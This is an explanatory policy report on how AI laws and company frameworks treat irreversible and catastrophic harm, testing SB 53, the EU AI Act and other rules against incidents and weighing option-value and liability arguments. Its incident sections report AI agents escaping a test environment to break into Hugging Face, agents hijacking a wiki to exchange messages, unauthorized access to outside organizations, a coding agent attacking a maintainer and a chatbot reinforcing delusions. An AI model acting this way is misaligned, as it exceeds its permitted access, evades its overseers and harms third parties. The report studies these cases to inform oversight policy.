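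Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, links the amount of human control over government decisions to whether their impacts can be reversed. It covers federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The directive describes four levels of impact on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems. Decisions often have impacts that are "reversible and brief" at Level I, likely to be reversible at Level II, difficult to reverse at Level III, and "irreversible, and are perpetual" at Level IV.

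A higher level brings stricter safeguards. At Levels I and II, software may make a decision without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. This suits irreversible harm because the check comes before the damage. However, the word "often" shows that permanence alone doesn't determine the level. A department answers a scored questionnaire about the whole system, and reversibility is only one of many questions, so a system whose mistakes were permanent but minor could still end up at Level II.

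In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA asks assessors to consider the scale, scope, probability and "reversibility" of possible harm. Suppose a city compares two errors in its welfare software, one that delays a payment by a week and another that leads social workers to separate a baby from its parents for two years. Only the late payment can be made up afterward, so the separation deserves attention first even if it affects fewer families. HUDERIA isn't legally binding, and a finding that harm is irreversible doesn't by itself require the city to abandon the software.

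### A filter in company frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out how the company would track and limit severe risks from its models. OpenAI would track a category of capability only if the risk met five criteria: it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with earlier technology) and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covered harm that people would feel at once, or that would be inevitable because no feasible remedy existed.

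This filter is broader than an irreversibility test because it also covers harm that is fast but reversible, such as a cyberattack that closes every port in a country within an hour, even if all the ports reopen in a month. It excludes harm that is both slow and fixable. If doctors gradually lost their diagnostic skills by relying on a model, the harm might be enormous, but hospitals would have years to notice and retrain them.

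OpenAI's framework tracked only severe risks, so a smaller harm did not qualify even if it was permanent. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The dollar figure is at least 200 times the one in SB 53, although OpenAI counted all economic damage and SB 53 counts only property damage. The mussel's extinction would be irremediable but far too small to count as severe. OpenAI's test therefore resembled "serious *and* irreversible", except that a harm could be instantaneous instead of irreversible.

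Risks that passed the filter became tracked categories, for which OpenAI set two capability levels. "High" required safeguards before release, and "Critical" required them during development. The 2025 version tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It dropped persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked before, although the EU code treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk that every signatory must assess.

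Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta applied it to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. If a model only gave significant help toward one, Meta said it would not release it.

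A company can rewrite such a filter without a legislature's approval, so the version date matters to anyone relying on one. SB 53 limits this freedom a little. A large frontier developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must also deal with catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a company can't leave out a risk of 60 deaths from a listed cause by setting its own higher threshold.

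### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Wording | Role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49)(b) and 73 | "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Trigger | Report within two days, with an exception for some providers |
| EU code, incident reporting | Same as the AI Act | Trigger | Initial report within two days |
| EU AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) | "easily corrigible or reversible" | Factor, one of 11 | Supports adding a use to the high-risk list or keeping it there |
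| EU code, nature of systemic risks | "difficult or impossible to reverse" | Factor, one of six contributing characteristics | Supports treating a risk as systemic, which brings testing and a decision on whether to proceed |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | From "reversible and brief" to "irreversible, and are perpetual" | Factor in the impact level | A human must make the final decision at the two highest levels |
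| HUDERIA, 2024 | "reversibility" | Factor, alongside scale, scope and probability | Higher priority in the assessment, with no automatic legal effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "instantaneous or irremediable" | Filter, one of five criteria | OpenAI tracks the category and sets levels that require safeguards |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | "instantaneous or irremediable" | Filter, one of four criteria | Meta applies thresholds for withholding a model or stopping its development |

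## Applying both kinds of test to the same events

California's SB 53 test and the environmental test give different results for four of the six events below. Three of the six are real and three are hypothetical. The SB 53 test is the law's full definition of catastrophic risk, including the list of conduct and the single-incident rule as well as the numerical thresholds. The environmental test applies the Rio Declaration's phrase "serious or irreversible damage" to damage of any kind, not only environmental damage.

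Applying the word "irreversible" requires choosing a time limit. For these six events, damage counts as reversible if people can restore the earlier state, or one that works equally well, within a year and at a reasonable cost. The one-year limit is as arbitrary as the 50-person threshold, and more of the damage would count as reversible under a ten-year limit.

SB 53 defines a risk, so applying it to a past event means asking whether a developer who foresaw the event would have foreseen a risk that met the definition of catastrophic. The duty to report incidents has its own conditions and sometimes leads to a different answer.

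### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which had left a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

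The models reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents running one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint once it knew who was responsible. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that had done most of the damage, delayed some of its training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

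Under SB 53, the conduct qualifies but the harm is too small. The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the statute lists. But nobody died or was injured, and neither company has described property damage anywhere near $1 billion.

OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in to California either, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also excludes some evaluations, but only from its clause on models that deceive their developer, and only if the tests were designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites it as a further reason OpenAI did not have to report.

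A lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report under the deception clause if its models deceived the company to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI, a research institute, says it is "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to report, and notes that the other three kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong, but that the work is not done.

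Officials learned about the break-in by other routes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. Alabama's attorney general later sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents, according to TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has also disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet without permission. The FRONTIER bill covers a loss of control even if it causes no injury, so it might have required OpenAI to report that access in the spring.

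The damage was mostly reversible. New machines and credentials work as well as the old ones. If strangers downloaded the private evaluation data, nobody can make it secret again, but its owners can write new test questions. It is harder to decide whether the damage was serious. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". But the damage probably was not serious under Preston's factors, because its effects were brief and Hugging Face had the means to manage them. A court that asked what such models might do next could still find that the incident revealed a threat of serious damage, and a developer could find a catastrophic risk under SB 53 for the same reason.

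### The dispute over EU law

OpenAI also disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably was not, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

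The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI did not intend a real-world test, but its test affected Hugging Face's real servers.

Küsters seems to have the stronger argument about the internal model, because a model that never reached the market falls outside Article 55 even if the exemption doesn't apply. His argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described separately from its "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI may have been required to report Sol's part in the incident, including the copying of private data.

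The EU's irreversibility trigger would not have required a report to the AI Office. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classes the break-in as a disruption of critical infrastructure, but software wrote the entry and it does not represent the OECD's official view. Even if that classification is right, the disruption was not "serious and irreversible", because Hugging Face repaired it. The code of practice's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches would more plausibly apply.

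Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. By October, the AI Office had found the documents from both companies insufficient and sent them formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). The office has had enforcement powers over such companies since August 2. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

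OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has been uneven. It filed an incident report with the Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the takeover did measurable harm. A Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems. The Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, and the European Commission (2025) left Article 55 reports out of its draft guidance on Article 73.

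### Stolen weights, with no injury so far

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model in March. The developer finds out within a week, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

The theft does not meet SB 53's definition because people committed it, and the model did nothing on the statute's list of conduct. That would be true even if a court accepted a claim that the developer had lost $2 billion in property, which would be hard to show while the developer still had the original. The reporting duty doesn't apply yet either, because nobody has been hurt.

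SB 53 does apply to the danger that follows from the theft, because a developer can foresee that thieves might use its model to build a weapon. A large developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but the law does not require it to tell the state that a theft has happened.

The environmental test gives the opposite result because of the word "irreversible". The police might arrest the thieves and seize their computers, but nobody could rule out other copies. The developer has permanently lost control over who uses the model.

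The theft of a model should be reported promptly because the stolen copy is most dangerous in the first months. A skeptic could reply that losing control of a file is not yet damage, and that the danger fades. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face break-in soon. If anyone could download an equally capable model by the following spring, the stolen copy would add little to the danger. That is a good reason to treat the theft as less grave than an extinction, but not to delay reporting it.

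### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, with sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

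The loss is more than six times SB 53's dollar threshold, and a court would probably count stolen cryptocurrency as intangible property. The theft still falls outside the definition because people directed it, and the clause on theft covers only theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

A prosecutor might rely on the clause on evading control, since the hijacked tool stopped serving its user, Binance. But the hackers arguably took control of the tool, which is different from the tool evading control. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the tool ran on a frontier model.

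Damage of $6.3 billion is serious, which is enough to meet the environmental test. It is probably not irreversible. Nobody can cancel a cryptocurrency transfer, but coins are interchangeable, so customers lose nothing if Binance replaces what they held. If Binance could not afford to, many customers would never get their money back. Whether their loss is reversible therefore depends more on the exchange's finances than on whether anyone catches the thieves. A trigger based on irreversibility alone would not cover this theft as long as Binance stayed solvent.

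### One death linked to a chatbot

Suppose a man with psychosis dies after months of conversations in which a chatbot reinforced his delusions. His family can show that he acted on its replies.

One death is 50 short of SB 53's threshold, but lowering the threshold to one would still not cover this case. The chatbot did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and its replies would be hard to describe as murder or assault. The developer would have to report even a single death from a loss of control, but it would answer that it never lost control, because the chatbot was working much as designed.

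Under the EU's definition, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The family and the company could disagree for years about what "indirectly" means when a man was already ill.

The death is serious and irreversible, and no payment makes up for it. The problem with using the environmental test here is that it would also cover many other harms, such as the death of a driver whom a model sent over a closed bridge. A legislature could ask companies to report each such death, but it could hardly ban every model that might cause one, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will be connected with some deaths.

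### Sexual deepfakes in very large numbers

Thousands of people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of minors. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the group AI Forensics showing that users made about 6,700 of these images an hour at the peak. A week at that rate would produce more than 1.1 million images.

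These images do not meet SB 53's definition. They caused no deaths, and it is doubtful that distress or humiliation counts as "serious injury". A human asked for each image, and making one is not among the listed crimes. If someone used an image for blackmail, the extortion would be that person's act. Users who did not know each other made the images separately, so the images are hard to describe as a single incident.

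The company can switch off the feature in an afternoon and delete the copies it hosts, but it cannot delete those on strangers' phones. Even if every website removes the images, a girl whose classmates have seen one of her cannot make them forget it, so the harm to her is irreversible. The total harm is also serious, which means the images meet the environmental test under either "serious" or "irreversible".

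### An engineered pathogen

Suppose a small group with some laboratory training gets expert-level help from a frontier model to make a virus more contagious, and then releases it in an airport. The virus kills 9,000 people in 30 countries within four months.

Both tests cover this event. The deaths far exceed 50, the release is a single incident, and the weapons clause applies because the model gave expert-level help that materially contributed. The deaths are irreversible, and the spread of the virus may be too, if it becomes established in the population and returns every winter.

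If a law applied the tests only after the release, the irreversibility test could be met before the casualty threshold. Three weeks in, doctors might have found 12 patients, far fewer than 50 and all still alive, but the virus might already have spread too widely to stop. A health official who knew this could call the damage irreversible and act then, while one who had to wait for the 51st serious case would lose days or weeks. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because its definition covers foreseeable harm, so the developer should have planned for such a release beforehand.

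Public health law already has a trigger for cases like this. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. The country doesn't have to predict deaths or prove that the harm is permanent, because governments made that judgment when they listed the diseases that must always be reported.

### The six events in a grid

| | Reversible within a year | Not reversible |
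|---|---|---|
| **SB 53's number met** | Binance theft, if Binance can repay its customers | Engineered pathogen |
| **SB 53's number not met** | Break-in at Hugging Face | Stolen weights; one death linked to a chatbot; sexual deepfakes |

The rows show only whether the harm is large enough. SB 53 covers only one of the two events in the top row, the pathogen. The Binance theft would fall outside the definition even if legislators cut the dollar threshold to $1.

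Covering the three events in the bottom right corner would require different amendments. A lower threshold for deaths or injuries, combined with a wider list of conduct, would cover the chatbot death. No such threshold, however low, would cover the theft of weights, because nobody has been killed or injured at the time of the theft. Covering the deepfakes would require a rule for adding up small harms and recognition of harm to dignity.

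The Hugging Face break-in is in the left column partly by luck. If the research model had left a working copy of itself on a server that OpenAI could not find, the event would belong in the right column. The grid also cannot show how common each kind of event is, because the six events were chosen for their differences, not at random.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried a similar exercise on ten incidents. Most of them belong to the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact. They assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in. Their question was when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to a state agency. Starting from 27 possible factors, they settled on eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

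- **Causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident?
- **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
- **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with a CBRN weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough without proof of harm.
- **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
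- **Harm.** What kind of harm was it, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
- **Spread.** Does containing it require countries to work together?
- **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
- **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues an alert so that countries can share information or help, or discards it.

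| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexual deepfakes in large numbers | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
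| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |

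The ricin result shows that the outcome of an assessment can depend on one uncertain fact. The assessors discarded the plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. If investigators had found that a model gave real help with the poison, the assessors would have escalated the plot directly.

The results for the deepfakes and the psychological harm are less certain than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that both escalated once the assessors added the individual cases together and judged their total severity, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's own descriptions. Each reached level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining these ratings. Other assessors could reasonably have stopped at an alert.

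Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on incidents they had selected, and no outside panel decided the right answers. Ten incidents are too few to measure how often the criteria fail. The sample also contains little of the routine trouble that a regulator would see every week, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the criteria would raise. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and the role of judgment, and they propose exercises with a wider range of participants.

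The Hugging Face break-in is a useful extra case because it came later. Under the framework, a loss of developer control calls for immediate escalation, so an assessor would not have to wait for injuries. But the assessor must first decide whether the event is in scope, and on scope the framework follows the exclusions in existing law. If Küsters is right that EU law exempts tests on unreleased models, an assessor could discard the break-in before considering that OpenAI had lost control.

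### Four layers of restoration

Gomez and colleagues judge irreversibility on four layers, asking in order whether people can contain the incident, restore control, restore the technical state of the systems involved, and restore the state of society. This is more useful than a single yes-or-no test because an incident can be reversible on one layer and permanent on another.

At Hugging Face, the companies contained the intrusion, regained control and rebuilt the machines, so only some lost trust and the copied data remain. A theft of weights fails on the first layer because nobody can stop the copies from spreading, even though the developer's own computers may work normally the next day. xAI can restore control and the technical state after the deepfakes by switching off a feature, so an engineer who looked only at the servers would call that incident reversible, but the victims' lives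 do not return to what they were.

The last layer is the hardest to judge because there is no definite way to check whether voters trust elections as much as they did two years ago. Technicians can make that kind of check on a database by comparing it with its backup. If a trigger counted harm as reversible only after full social recovery, almost every well-publicized incident might qualify as irreversible.

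The exercise offers little evidence on whether irreversibility deserves its own criterion. Irreversibility helped to escalate the two Russian incidents, but only together with the criteria on patterns and spread. No reported incident escalated on irreversibility alone. The irreversibility criterion also requires effects in more than one country, so it would not cover a permanent but local loss, such as the extinction of the mussel in a single river.

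### Faults in the existing rules

Gomez and colleagues found four design faults in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The most relevant to irreversible harm is that both laws usually require proof of harm before a company has to report. A developer may know that someone has stolen its weights but never hear of the injuries that follow elsewhere, while the people who could count the injured don't know about the theft. They would require a report before any harm occurs if there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

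The paper says that under SB 53 a theft of weights counts if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the statute's whistleblower chapter. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury, which makes the law's fault worse than the paper describes. The paper's criticism of the EU is a little too strong, because the voluntary code of practice's five-day deadline for reporting a theft of weights already applies without any injury.

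Another fault is that the laws assess each incident separately, as SB 53 does with its "single incident" rule. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead requires banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures that have the same root cause. Under a similar rule, a regulator could assess a million deepfakes from one badly designed feature as one event.

The paper also objects to thresholds that companies cannot apply in practice. A developer cannot measure "serious harm to a person's health", and would need to map much of EU law to know when it had breached fundamental rights. At the other extreme, SB 53's figures are so high that a breach causing psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them. This criticism is fair for SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but not for its reporting duty, under which one injury is enough if the developer has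 lost control. DORA again lies in between, with thresholds that include more than 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses.

The remaining fault is that the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but this did not become an incident on any particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Companies would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously, and then set a level or rate of increase that required a report.

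A tolerance works well for fraud, because banks can refund the money, but less well for deaths. If chatbots contributed to 20 deaths a month when monitoring began and that number never changed, a trigger based only on increases would never require a report.

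## Deciding whether irreversibility justifies a separate trigger

A legislature could cover stolen model weights and similar losses by adding an irreversibility trigger to its AI law. The trigger could delay useful models and would add another term for lawyers to dispute. The main arguments for it are that waiting for information has value and that compensation has limits. Opponents can answer that every event is irreversible in some sense, and that a count of deaths already captures most of what matters.

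### The value of waiting

The argument about waiting goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. They imagined a government choosing whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, before it knows what either choice is worth. If the government preserves the forest, it can still allow logging later, but it can't get the forest back once loggers clear it. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the government should reduce its estimate of logging's expected benefits to account for losing the option to preserve the forest later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

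Economists call this kind of benefit option value, or quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher later set out three conditions for it. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink over time, and at least one choice must be irreversible.

Suppose a company can release an AI model now or wait one period. Each period of use brings benefits worth 10. The model has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it will cause 100 in damage in the second period if it is still in use. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is harmful, even if the company waits.

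| Choice | The company can withdraw the model | The company cannot withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + (0.85 × 10) = 18.5 | 10 + 10 − (0.15 × 100) = 5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 |

The middle column describes a company that runs the model on its own servers. It can release now, collect the first 10, and switch the model off if the news is bad. The right-hand column describes a company that publishes the weights and can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Immediate release is still worth 5, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting is worth 8.5, so a rule that made the company wait would be worthwhile if it cost less than 3.5 to run.

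Waiting has value only because of what can be learned in the first period. If nobody learned anything, releasing the model in the second period would bring a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 15. The company would do better never to release it, so waiting would be worth nothing.

The result also depends on the probability of harm. With the same benefits and damage, waiting is better when that probability is above about 11 percent, but immediate release has a positive value up to 20 percent. Between those two figures, an ordinary cost-benefit test would therefore approve immediate release when the company should wait. Below 11 percent, the company should release the model immediately, even though the release can never be reversed.

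In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He proposed a separate principle for catastrophic harm, which calls for special precautions against the worst case. His proposal is a precedent for treating size and permanence as different grounds for action, though it doesn't say how much a regulator should pay.

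### When waiting teaches little

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone cuts down the forest. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption is doubtful for AI, because developers discover many faults only when large numbers of people use a model.

If the company in the example waits and runs tests that catch only half of all harmful models, there is still a 7.5 percent chance that a harmful model passes and does a net 90 of damage. Waiting is then worth 8.5 minus 6.75, or 1.75, which is less than the 5 from immediate release. The tests would have to catch about 74 percent of harmful models for waiting to be better.

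The company could avoid this dilemma with a limited trial, offering the model to a tenth of its users, on its own servers, for the first period. If the trial revealed any danger as reliably as a full release, this approach would be worth 1 for the first period plus 8.5 for the second. The total of 9.5 is higher than the value of either waiting or publishing the weights immediately. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for requiring the company to try the reversible step first than for requiring it to do nothing.

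### Delay has permanent costs too

Waiting also causes a permanent loss, because people never get back the benefit they miss in the first period. The better choice depends on whether that loss is larger than the permanent loss from release. If the first-period benefit is 20 instead of 10, perhaps because the model helps hospitals treat an infection that is spreading now, releasing the weights immediately is worth 20 + 10 − 15 = 15, while waiting is still worth 8.5. Immediate release is better whenever the first-period benefit exceeds 13.5.

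In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck argues that regulation involves two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. A power company can't recover what it has spent on equipment to clean its smoke, so a government that acts now loses the chance to learn that the equipment is unnecessary before the money is spent. But waiting may allow pollution that lasts for decades.

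Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether the damage will be $10 or $30 from then on, and the two are equally likely. The standard calculation shows a net benefit of $500 million from acting now. But waiting is better by $87 million, because the government can avoid the expense if the damage falls to $10.

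That answer assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant breaks down each year. If only 1 percent does, acting now is better by $162 million. Changing how long the harm lasts reverses the decision, even though the pollutant eventually breaks down in both cases. This is evidence that permanence matters by degrees.

Greater uncertainty favors delay in Pindyck's model, which is a problem for the precautionary principle. If the two possible figures are $0 and $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is now better by $506 million. Waiting is still better by $341 million when the pollutant breaks down more slowly. The government would regret spending $2 billion on a substance that turned out to be harmless, and a wider range of outcomes increases that regret.

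Pindyck acknowledges in the earlier paper that it may be extreme to assume that none of a policy's cost can be recovered. In the $87 million case, acting at once would be the better choice if the government could recover about three-quarters of the $2 billion by repealing the policy after ten years. A duty to report stolen weights comes close to meeting this condition, since most of its cost is staff time that companies stop paying for when the duty ends. A one-year ban on a useful medical model does not, because repealing it later would not make up for the year patients went without the model. Option value is therefore a better argument for cheap duties that a legislature can repeal than for prohibitions.

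Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, accepts Pindyck's kind of objection. He notes that limits on fossil fuels might lead a country to build more nuclear power plants, which also carry irreversible risks. He also considers the argument that future generations will be richer and know more, so they will be better able to deal with problems when they arise. That argument has some force for damage that people can still repair later, but little for the extinction of a species, because money and knowledge may not bring it back.

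Keeping an option open can also hurt the people least able to bear it. If a state delayed a model that gave sound medical advice, patients without a good doctor nearby might lose a great deal, even though the delay would matter little to everyone else.

### Who pays, and who is left to be paid

The company that decides whether to publish the weights may not bear all the harm from a mistake. If the harm is 100 but the company would go bankrupt after paying 20, immediate release is worth 10 + 10 − (0.15 × 20) = 17 to the company, while waiting is worth 8.5. The company would publish, although society would be better off if it waited.

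Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. According to a commentary published by LawAI, damages might bankrupt the company, or the disaster might leave no working legal system to enforce the award.

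In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil observes that once a harm is large enough to ruin a company, any further increase makes no difference to its finances. This can greatly weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm. For example, a company worth $50 billion might have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so liability gives the company no financial reason to buy it.

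Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. If a model causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, a court would order the developer to pay for that harm and for the larger risk it had taken. If the fault in the $50 billion company's model had a 50 percent chance of first causing such a near miss, an extra $10 billion award would make the company face the full $5 billion of expected harm.

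The method works less well as warnings become rarer. With a 5 percent chance of a near miss, the award would have to be $100 billion, twice what the company is worth. A punitive award that large might also violate the US Constitution's Due Process Clause. In a post for LawAI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also concedes that developers might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would reduce that problem by basing the punitive award heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated.

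Weil's framework also includes strict liability, which applies without proof of carelessness, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk he gave in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026). An insurer would have a reason to examine the model before any accident. But no insurer could pay $5 trillion, so the largest risks would remain uncovered.

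### The same figures as sword and shield

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets four alternative thresholds:

- at least 100 deaths
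- at least 500 serious injuries
- at least $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

These thresholds avoid some of the faults in SB 53. They do not count an injury as equal to a death, and they cover harm from one event or accumulated over any 12 months. A model that caused ten deaths a month at different hospitals would reach the threshold in the tenth month. The infrastructure threshold has no number and does not require permanent damage, so a 30-hour blackout could qualify even though it would not count as irreversible in the EU.

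The bill would make it much easier for victims to win a case. They would not have to prove that the model was defective, which is hard when the developer holds the evidence. If several frontier developers had worked on a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, which helps when another is bankrupt. A developer could not use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, or avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

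None of this gives developers more money to compensate victims. The institute describes the danger as harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb", and its summary doesn't mention compulsory insurance. Strict liability could pay the victims of a $5 billion disaster and push a large company to take more care, but it would do little of either for a $5 trillion disaster.

The bill's provision on published weights comes closest to addressing irreversibility. For five years after release, a developer would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or of models that others derived from them. Copies of the weights would outlast that period, and if someone used one in a nerve gas attack in the sixth year, the victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law.

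Illinois's SB 3444 used nearly the same figures to limit liability instead. If a developer's carelessness helped terrorists kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, and nobody else was seriously hurt, the families could sue it for negligence. If the attack killed 100, the developer would owe nothing as long as it had not been reckless and had met the bill's conditions. Those conditions were light. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer did not need to publish a new protocol or report if it saw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

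Fortune (2026) quotes Weil calling this approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement. OpenAI supported it, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people have the technology. But the shield started at $1 billion, and several developers could pay many times that, so it would have removed liability for some harms where liability still deters, even if it deters little for the very worst disasters.

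The bill did not become law. The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

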